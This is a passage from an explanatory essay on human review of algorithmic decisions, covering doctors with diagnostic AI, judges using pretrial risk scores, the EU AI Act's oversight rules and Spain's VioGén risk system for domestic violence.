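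Missing information is a stronger reason to keep a doctor involved. The AI's high scores mostly come from cases that a person had already organized, and the trial with the public shows how far results can fall when an untrained person supplies the facts. This gap may close, since Medical Economics notes that the comparisons behind the essay include AMIE, an AI that outperformed doctors in simulated examinations. Robert Wachter, a physician who has argued that the best care will come from doctors with AI, also expects AI to learn to pick out what matters in a messy real case. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) mainly objects that the essay undervalues the work doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and patients' wish for that work.

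John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, made a similar point when he asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency department (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Many people surely would not, but a patient can want both a doctor at the bedside and the most accurate diagnosis. A patient who learned that the doctor's review made errors more likely might prefer that the doctor explain the AI's diagnosis without changing it.

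Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that decades of attempts to improve health care give reason for caution. Researchers commonly distinguish the quality of what clinicians do from what then happens to patients, and in Penda's trial the records improved but the patients didn't measurably do better. The same distinction applies to claims for doctors working with AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, accepts that AI alone can beat doctors who have access to it on complex reasoning tasks, and calls for studies with patients in working clinics. A trial that randomly assigned patients to AI with or without a doctor's approval would address the dispute directly.

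### Who answers for the decision

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two physicians who worked on the 2024 trial, have since argued that doctors should keep some responsibilities however accurate AI becomes. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), these are weighing the patient's circumstances, accepting risk and answering for the outcome.

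Choosing a test or treatment depends partly on the patient's values. An AI might correctly estimate a 5% chance of cancer, but a frail 88-year-old may reasonably refuse the biopsy that a 40-year-old would want. Somebody has to find out what the patient cares about, and the patient has to be able to say no. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge of the decision, but a weaker reason to let that person overrule the 5% estimate. Doctors already take responsibility for treatment based on laboratory results that they don't recalculate.

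Regulators have mostly not drawn this distinction. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ (2026). Epocrates, a medical reference service, says that payment rules have no category for care without a clinician and that liability rules are written for care that a person supervises.

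A doctor who must approve every AI diagnosis is therefore answerable for errors that, judging by these trials, she will often miss. Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers share the accountability. Both can track an AI's results over thousands of patients, while a doctor sees one patient at a time and may never learn which diagnoses were wrong.

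## Judges and pretrial risk scores

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free until trial. The judge may release the person on a promise to return, demand cash bail (money the defendant must deposit with the court before leaving jail) or order detention. In many places, an algorithm scores the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest.

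Detention can make a harmless person lose a job, and release can lead to another crime. A patient can usually say which risks she would rather take with her own body, but a judge has to weigh the opposing interests of the defendant and a possible future victim. This makes it hard to tell whether a judge is predicting badly or pursuing a different aim.

### What the score uses and what the judge sees

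Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is much simpler than the AI systems that doctors use. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and they do not include race or gender. The PSA produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime.

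The PSA calculates these scores the same way everywhere. Each jurisdiction then uses its own framework, which reflects local circumstances and values, to turn them into a recommendation (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). Two people with the same scores can therefore get different recommendations in different jurisdictions.

A judge has more information than a risk score uses, including the details of the charge and the police officer's account of the arrest. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* points out that in a live hearing the judge also sees the defendant's demeanour. The judge may learn that the defendant is homeless, has a mental illness or has threatened a witness. Some of this information could be as decisive as Meehl's broken leg, but some could mislead.

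### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and detains 30. Fourteen of the 70 miss court or are arrested again, so the failure rate among those released is 20%. Nobody knows how many of the other 30 would have failed. The judge chose well if 25 would have, but detained 27 people for nothing if only three would have, and the court's records would look the same in both cases.

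Court records show whether defendants failed only if the judge released them. This selective labels problem makes it hard to compare the judge with an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm would have released ten people the judge detained, and detained ten people the judge released, five of whom failed. The algorithm's choice is better if fewer than five of the ten people the judge detained would have failed, but we can't observe that number because they were in jail.

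An algorithm can look better than it is if a researcher assumes that detained people would have behaved like released people with similar records. The judge may have detained them because of something that isn't in the records, such as a threat made in court.

In their study of bail decisions in New York City, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) partly got around this problem with a comparison that doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Cases reach judges more or less by chance, so lenient and stricter judges see similar defendants on average. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. They had an algorithm choose which of them to detain, riskiest first, until its release rate matched that of the stricter judges, then compared its failures with theirs.

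The algorithm was better than the stricter judges at choosing whom to detain. A wider simulation, which had to estimate missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, suggested that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while detaining the same number of people, or detain up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. These figures are for an algorithm deciding alone, so they don't show what would happen if judges saw its predictions and could reject them.

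### How good are judges' overrides?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who saw an algorithm's scores and recommendations. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

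A strict judge will have fewer failures among the people she releases because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her failures with those there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but prefers a different cut-off would have the same number of failures as the algorithm in this comparison.

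They still needed the missing outcomes, and they also used the near-random assignment of cases. For example, if judges who release 80% of the defendants below some risk score see 12% of them fail, and judges who release 90% see 13% fail, extending the trend suggests that 14% would fail if everyone in the group were released. Many judges already released nearly all the low-risk defendants, so the extrapolation was usually short.

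By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the *Review of Economic Studies* version. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. A more sophisticated algorithm would have cut this rate by only another 0.4 points, so the simple score already captured most of what the recorded facts could predict.

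The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. The failure rate was 15.9% among the people judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have failed. This result is fragile, because if the true rate for everyone were two points higher, which is within the margin of error, about 21% of the detained would have failed and the judges would have done better than chance. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more secure.

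### What the better judges did differently

The judges who did well were hard to identify from their biographies. Experience, gender, race, political party and a background as a prosecutor made no clear difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and treated the facts it used in much the same way.

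The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, so whatever else they took into account was useful. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, and would have made better decisions by weighing the algorithm's facts in their usual way and ignoring everything else.

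The weaker judges gave more weight to an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number, neither of which predicted failure well. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to set cash bail. The better judges more often required supervision, treatment for addiction or no contact with a victim. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, addiction and money, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race.

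These comparisons are only suggestive, because the estimates for individual judges are noisy and the "better" group consists of every judge whom the researchers were less than 90% sure had done worse than the algorithm. Some of those judges probably did worse. But judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, so the differences between judges weren't just luck.

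### Two trials of the same score

The study of the 62 judges can't show whether the score helped them, because they all had it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly varied whether the judge saw the PSA. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed the trial's first 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They counted a decision as wrong if the judge set cash bail for someone who would not have been rearrested after simple release, or released someone who was then rearrested.

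Random assignment solves part of the selective labels problem because the two groups of defendants should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Suppose judges release 60 such people per 100 cases when they see the score and 55 when they don't. They must then have set unnecessary bail for five fewer people per 100 cases when they saw the score, even though nobody knows how many such people there were in total.

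No group had its cases decided by the score alone. When a judge set bail for someone who would have been released under the score, the researchers could not observe how that person would have behaved if released without bail. They therefore calculated the best and worst results the score alone could have produced.

Showing judges the risk score didn't measurably reduce their wrong decisions, so the trial found no augmentation. Decisions based on the score alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary bail than the judges did. When the researchers gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, its decisions were also harsher than the judges'.

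Whether the judges were better overall depends on how bad one considers unnecessary bail compared with a release followed by a new arrest. If it is at least 1.78 times as bad, the judges were clearly better. Below that threshold, the data are inconclusive. In a longer preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) put the threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The score alone was not clearly better at any ratio.

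This result doesn't necessarily contradict what Angelova and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. The Wisconsin analysis evaluated the score at its own cut-off, which was stricter than the judges'. A stricter cut-off produces more unnecessary bail even if the score ranks people well. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, which removed that difference. A score could therefore rank defendants better than most judges do and still recommend bail too often.

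Imai and colleagues report a similar trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The table compares the two trials, using percentages calculated from the published counts and shares.

| | Wisconsin, no score | Wisconsin, with score | Utah, no score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score recommended more than simple release | 36% | 35% | 34% | 36% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
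| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

The recommendation based on the score was stricter than simple release for about a third of defendants in both places, but judges in Utah set cash bail about three times as often as those in Wisconsin. In both trials, seeing the score brought judges' decisions slightly closer to the recommendations. This made judges in Utah more lenient, while the overall use of bail in Wisconsin hardly changed. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, likewise concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

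The Utah judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. The researchers obtained those files, so they could compare people who got bail with released people whose files, including the police officer's written account, were similar. The files are a stronger basis for estimating missing outcomes than criminal records alone, but the comparison still assumes that nothing outside the file influenced both the decision and the outcome.

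### Same risk, different decisions

Two judges can agree on a defendant's risk and still reach different decisions without either making a mistake. Suppose both put the chance of a new arrest at 30%. One thinks that detaining someone unnecessarily is half as bad as releasing someone who offends, which puts her threshold for detention at one in three, so she releases him. The other thinks it is only a quarter as bad, which puts his threshold at one in five, so he detains him.

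Comparing judges at their own release rates allows for this kind of difference, but not for a judge who weighs the harms differently for different defendants. Suppose the first judge has two more cases. A single man has a 35% chance of a new arrest, which is above her threshold, so she detains him. A mother who is the only carer for two children has a 40% chance. The judge thinks that detaining the mother unnecessarily would be twice as bad as detaining the man unnecessarily, and as bad as releasing someone who then commits a crime. That raises the threshold for the mother to 50%, so the judge releases her. An algorithm that had to release one of the two would choose the man, whose risk is lower, and a researcher who counts only arrests would record the judge's choice as worse.

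Judges may also disagree about how much bail changes what defendants do, a factual question that a risk score can't settle. The score predicts what will happen if the defendant goes free, but as Imai and colleagues point out, it doesn't predict how much an intervention would change that. They distinguish people who wouldn't offend either way, people who would offend either way, people whom bail would stop from offending, and people whom it would make more likely to offend. Among 100 defendants with a 30% risk of arrest, bail might prevent 25 of the 30 expected arrests or only five. A judge who believes it prevents five has good reason to release more of them.

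Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

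One reason was that the judges were systematically lenient to young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. Many people think the young deserve a second chance because they are less to blame for what they do. A judge who acts on that belief will knowingly release some high-risk people. If reoffending is the only measure, this leniency looks the same as bad prediction.

### Telling aims from mistakes

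The law in the city Angelova and colleagues studied made judges' decisions easier to evaluate, because it allows bail judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. A judge who released a mother out of sympathy would exceed her legal role, even if many people would approve. But the judge might still predict those risks well, so the researchers tested whether other aims could explain their results.

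The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when each failure was weighted by its cost to society. A greater concern for serious crime than for missed court dates therefore does not seem to explain the judges' results. Leniency towards some groups does not seem to explain them either, because at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group when the researchers separated defendants by race, age, education and severity of charge. The more accurate judges also tended to be racially fairer, which suggests that judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness. About a third of all the judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants of equal risk.

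These tests can't rule out every aim a judge might have. For example, sorting defendants by age won't reveal mercy towards parents. But the judges generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. The judges had little chance to learn about a defendant's family, so compassion is less likely to explain most of their overrides.

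The weaker judges' reactions to other cases are also hard to defend. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. The better judges showed no such change. The earlier case provided almost no information about the next defendant's risk, and the effect had worn off by the fourth shift. A considered view about public safety should last longer. Fear of public anger might explain the reaction, but that would mean the judges were protecting themselves.

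Ashesh Rambachan developed a more demanding test, which allows judges to have private information and their own thresholds. Suppose 40% of the people with an old warrant whom a judge releases miss court, while at most 25% of the people with no fixed address whom she detains would have done so. If she detains people whose risk is above her threshold and releases the rest, her threshold must be at least 40% to explain the releases and at most 25% to explain the detentions. Since no threshold can be both, she must be misjudging the risks, unless she thinks that a warrant or an address should itself change how much risk is acceptable.

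According to Courthouse News, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes of this kind. The figure is a minimum because the test counts a judge as mistaken only when no consistent set of aims could explain the judge's choices. The 90% in the mid-Atlantic city comes from a less lenient test. The true share of judges who predict badly probably lies somewhere between the two, although the studies cover different cities and different judges.

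Researchers can show that some overrides are mistakes, and can rule out several explanations other than error for many others, but they can't tell whether a particular release was an error or an act of mercy. That would be easier if judges had to record a reason for each override. A judge who wrote "likely to attend court" would be making a prediction, which researchers could check if she released the defendant, while one who wrote "only carer for two children" would be making a claim about what matters.

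### How a recommendation changes the decision

A recommendation can influence a judge even when it adds no information. Kentucky's judges were already receiving risk scores when, in June 2011, the state also began recommending lenient bail for people who scored below a cut-off. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases with and without the recommendation and found that it increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for people near the cut-off.

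Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for the judges. If someone they release commits a crime, they can say that they followed official advice. This is plausible, though the judges might also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what policymakers wanted.

In a 2023 version of the paper, Albright found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed them more than others. Such a gap can grow even when each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, if the judges most likely to follow lenient recommendations have more white defendants.

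Public pressure affects judges too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and missed court dates and new arrests changed little. The judges are unlikely to have changed their view of the right threshold for detention for just a few weeks, so the election probably changed how much a mistake would hurt them personally.

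### Who should set the cut-off?

Someone has to decide how much risk justifies detention. Evidence from Kentucky shows that this choice matters even when the judge formally makes the final decision, because moving the cut-off for a recommendation changes what judges do.

The case for letting the legislature decide is that the choice involves balancing liberty against safety, and voters can remove lawmakers whose choice they dislike. A common rule would also treat people more equally. It is hard to justify detaining someone because a strict judge happened to be on duty. In the mid-Atlantic city, some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, although chance largely determined who got which judge.

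However, lawmakers may set the cut-off too low because of selective labels. A crime by someone on pretrial release has a victim and may make the news, but nobody can point to a particular person in jail who would have stayed out of trouble, so there is much less pressure to release more people. A single cut-off written into a statute also can't allow for the mother with two children.

The tool's designers are best placed to estimate how many people each cut-off would detain, how many crimes it would prevent and how the effects would differ between groups. But they can't work out from those estimates how many unnecessary detentions are worth one prevented crime, and nobody elected them to decide. If they choose a cut-off without explaining their choice, judges and the public may mistake a value judgement for a scientific finding.

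Letting judges set the threshold allows them to consider what detention would do to a particular person. It also protects defendants when the official threshold is too harsh, as it may have been in Wisconsin. The objections are that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city used this freedom badly, and that when each judge has a separate threshold, the outcome depends partly on which judge a defendant happens to get.

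It is probably best for a legislature or another accountable public body to say how bad it considers each kind of mistake, and for the designers to work out the matching cut-off and publish its expected effects. Judges could still depart from the cut-off for a stated reason, such as a fact missing from the score or unusually severe harm from detention. The public body should also review the cut-off regularly and count the people detained unnecessarily under it. That number would have to be estimated, because court records cannot show what detained people would have done if released.

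## Officials who must review an algorithm's recommendation

A judge who disagrees with a risk score can ignore it. The European Union wants officials in its member states to have the same power when they use AI for important decisions, such as which women the police should protect from a violent partner. Its AI Act therefore requires human oversight, which means that a person checks an AI's output and can stop or change it. The Act's drafters also warned about automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to simply accept what the AI recommends, but they assumed that a well-designed system and a well-prepared reviewer would be enough to prevent it.

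### What the AI Act requires

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. One example is AI that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, who develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider can build safeguards into the system or specify safeguards for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The system must enable the people who oversee it to:

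- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose reviewers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

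Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. The provider must make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer handles in a day, which may matter more. Awareness is also weak protection, since Skitka and her colleagues found that training people about automation bias only partly worked. Article 14 has no similar warning about automation neglect, although doctors in several experiments lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

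Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, has an extra rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer misses one false match in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25, but the second reviewer doesn't help when the same resemblance fools them both. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are some of the most likely uses.

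An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has since 2018 given people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based *solely* on automated processing. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The AI Act covers decisions that people make with an AI's help, and is meant to ensure that those people play a real part in the decisions.

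### When the rules start to apply

As of December 2026, Article 14 is not yet binding. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the date in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI. The omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| High-risk systems | Human oversight rules apply from |
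|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Public authorities' systems already in use when the rules start | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The delay was partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act weren't ready. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff, but left in place the separate requirement for trained reviewers. Under the general duty, organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

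### How VioGén rates risk

Spain's VioGén is an example of such oversight in practice. The Interior Ministry launched it in 2007 to predict whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) classifies it as probably high-risk under the Act, though it is debatable whether such a simple formula counts as AI.

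When a woman reports an assault, an officer interviews her, looks at other evidence and answers 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon or has threatened suicide. VioGén adds up the weights of the risk factors that are present, and the total determines her risk level. The details in this table come from *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. The points are from an earlier version of the questionnaire, and the intervals are from the version introduced in 2019.

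| Risk level | Points | Routine reassessment | Share of active cases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unappreciated | up to 9.4 | | 45.3% |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | every 60 days | 41.8% |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | every 30 days | 12.0% |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | within 7 days | 0.8% |
| Extreme | over 45.3 | within 72 hours | 0.02% |

The level determines how much protection she gets. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her home, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. The officer also sends the score to the prosecutors and judges who will handle her case.

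The developers wanted the lowest cut-off to miss few women who would suffer more violence, and they wanted most serious cases to be rated above medium. They also wanted the number of women given each rating to match the resources available for protection. A "low" rating therefore reflects both a forecast and a decision about how to share out police time. An officer who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether she disagrees with the forecast or with the decision.

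### How often officers change the rating

Spanish officials told the New York Times that officers keep VioGén's rating about 95% of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024, reprinted in The Star). Eticas had used the same figure two years earlier and traced it to a 2014 publication, so it may be quite old.

In *IA que sugiere soluciones*, Sanz Gallardo (2026) argues that VioGén's recommendation is often, in effect, the decision. The rating anchors the officer's view of the case and comes with a ready-made set of police measures, and heavy workloads encourage officers to accept the rating. This is plausible, but a 95% acceptance rate is weak evidence of automation bias, because even a perfect reviewer would accept nearly all the ratings if they were nearly always right.

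The figure is hard to interpret for two other reasons. Under the rules Eticas described, officers could raise a rating but not lower it, so an officer who thought a rating was too high had to leave it alone, and the statistics counted her as accepting it. Officers also answer the questions that produce the rating, so it already reflects some of their judgement. To find out whether officers trust VioGén too much, the ministry would need to record their own assessments before they see the rating, then compare both the assessments and the ratings with what happened.

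### When the rating was too low

Lobna Hemid reported her husband to the police near Madrid in January 2022, after he had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the officers accepted the rating. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. The police had not interviewed her neighbours, who had heard her screams, or staff at her children's school, who said they had seen signs of trouble. According to a police report, she was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home.

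Hemid had obtained a restraining order, but her husband largely ignored it and moved to within 500 metres of her home. Her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help and says the lawyer told him the police wouldn't act because of the low score. By then the family had important new information, but the old rating apparently discouraged anyone from using it. Low-risk cases were due for routine reassessment only every 60 days, so her first reassessment might have come after her death.

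In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. After an interview of about five hours, VioGén rated her risk as negligible. She went to court the next day with a swollen black eye and asked for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the VioGén score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. The judge could have checked the police assessment independently, but relied partly on the same score.

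In 2020, Spain's National Court ordered the Interior Ministry to pay her family compensation for an error in calculating the risk. Estévez Mendoza discusses the judgment in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*.

Another woman, Luz, repeatedly received low ratings because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. Some of the officers knew her personally. After a lawyer who specialises in such cases helped her give the police the facts, her rating rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection. The lawyer's help, which came before the algorithm calculated the new rating, was the most useful human contribution in her case.

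### What these deaths show about the score

The New York Times found the risk ratings of 98 women whom a current or former partner later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, as negligible or low risk. (Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of all the women killed after an assessment, and the ministry wouldn't release their ratings.)

The score still seems to have been better than guessing. Women rated medium or higher made up 6% to 13% of active cases between 2015 and 2021, but 44% of the 98 women killed. If the score had been unrelated to who would die, those percentages should have been about the same. The comparison is rough, because ratings change during a case and the 98 women died over a longer period. Police protection may also have saved some of the women with high ratings, which would make the score look less accurate than it was.

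The score can be informative and still miss many women who are in danger. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. An 8% risk may be low enough for a police force with few officers to accept, but "negligible" describes it badly and gives an officer little reason to look further.

The ministry replied that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were later killed. The ministry added that some killings came more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. It also said that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%, and that VioGén had undoubtedly helped to reduce violence. In 2024, after three women were killed within 24 hours, the interior minister said he still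 had "absolute confidence" in the system.

Because homicide is rare, a scale that predicts it can produce far more false alarms than correct warnings. In 2019, VioGén gained an extra scale for homicide risk. Eticas reports a specificity of 0.60 for it, which means it would wrongly flag about 40 of every 100 women who were not going to be killed. Among 100,000 active cases, that is about 40,000 false alarms, in a country where partners killed about 15 previously assessed women a year. No police force could guard everyone flagged. An officer's judgement can't remove this problem either, though it could help if the officer knew something specific about one woman.

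The fall in repeat attacks is weaker evidence. Spain changed its laws, courts and services for victims over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from VioGén. Eticas cites researchers who say the police can't ethically leave one group of women unassessed for comparison. Protecting women also makes it harder to tell whether their risk scores were right. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that police data usually leave out what officers did, so a case in which they prevented an attack looks like one that was never dangerous. Researchers studying bail have a similar problem, because they can't observe what detained people would have done if released.

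Still, VioGén may well be better than what it replaced. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) found that hardly anyone outside the far right thought things would be better without it. Before VioGén, a woman's protection depended more on the experience of the officer she met.

### Changes to VioGén

The Ministerio del Interior has since changed the system. Its new protocol, set out in *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. The updated software, VioGén 2, can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and officers have to enter more information, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Removing the no-risk rating should make it harder to dismiss a case, and more information could improve the forecast, but neither change shows whether officers notice the system's mistakes.

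The Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén because only 1% of cases were rated high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*, 2026). By November 2026, 1,046 of the 106,992 active cases had one of those ratings (Europa Press, *Interior sitúa en 106.992 los casos activos por violencia de género*, 2026). The small share doesn't prove that the ratings are too low. It was even smaller in 2021, and it partly depends on how much protection the police can provide.

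In the same month, Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to disclose VioGén's technical failures, according to the journalist Javier Sánchez (*Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*, 2026). On 1 December the acting interior minister announced another new police assessment, which will include digital harassment and economic control (RTVE, *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad*, 2026). The next government will have to introduce it (Borraz, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, 2026).

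If VioGén is a high-risk system, the ministry has until August 2030 to comply with Article 14, because the system is already in use. A significant change to its design after 2 December 2027 would make that article apply sooner.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

VioGén's records can't show how officers would have treated the same advice from a colleague. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance. The researchers said the prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert.

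In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert when other evidence contradicted the prediction. The researchers concluded that there was no automation bias. By the definition used here, though, people could have given too much weight to both kinds of advice.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants did this with ethnic stereotypes, to a similar extent whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. A reviewer who does this is worse than one who accepts every recommendation. If an algorithm underrates teachers from two ethnic groups equally often, and the reviewer corrects its mistakes about only one group, the final decisions will be unfair to the other.

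The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It ran soon after a Dutch scandal in which the tax authority, using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade. The result may instead reflect other differences between the civil servants and the members of the public in the second experiment.

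A label could still matter in other settings. For example, when officials review identical recommendations for grading students, the gap between two groups of students could be larger if the officials believe the recommendations came from an AI.

The recommendations were the same, so the quality of the AI couldn't explain the difference. The label might make officials leave more unfair grades alone, or it might make them correct grades more readily for some students than for others. Asking officials to intervene more often might help with the first problem but could worsen the second.

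In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment, people favoured advice that matched a stereotype whether it came from an AI or a human expert. This suggests that removing an AI label wouldn't reliably make reviewers fair. A public body should therefore check who benefits when its reviewers change a recommendation, as well as how often they change one.

### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies on human oversight and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and their overrides often make its decisions worse. The bail judges are an example.

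Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm. A government that would find it hard to justify using a flawed algorithm on its own can defend it by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that built the algorithm can blame that person, who had little power over its design. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted by The Star, describes the same problem in VioGén, saying that people credit the system when it works and blame a human for not monitoring it properly when it fails.

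Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case and reject it.

Spain could run such a test without leaving any woman unprotected. The ministry could take old cases with known outcomes and have officers assess them with and without VioGén's rating. It could include cases that VioGén had rated too low, then count how many of those the officers raised and how often they raised a rating for no good reason. Written files would leave out the interview, so the test couldn't measure everything officers contribute, but it would be much better evidence than the 95% figure.

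The best objection to Green's proposal is that people can also die while an agency waits for proof. If VioGén was better than unaided police judgement in 2007, a long delay would have left women with worse protection. One answer is to require evidence in stages, with a small trial first and a deadline for publishing results. Another is for the agency to admit that the algorithm largely decides and accept responsibility for its errors. The Escarraman judgment shows that a court can hold the state liable even when an officer had the power to change the rating.

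### What a reviewer needs

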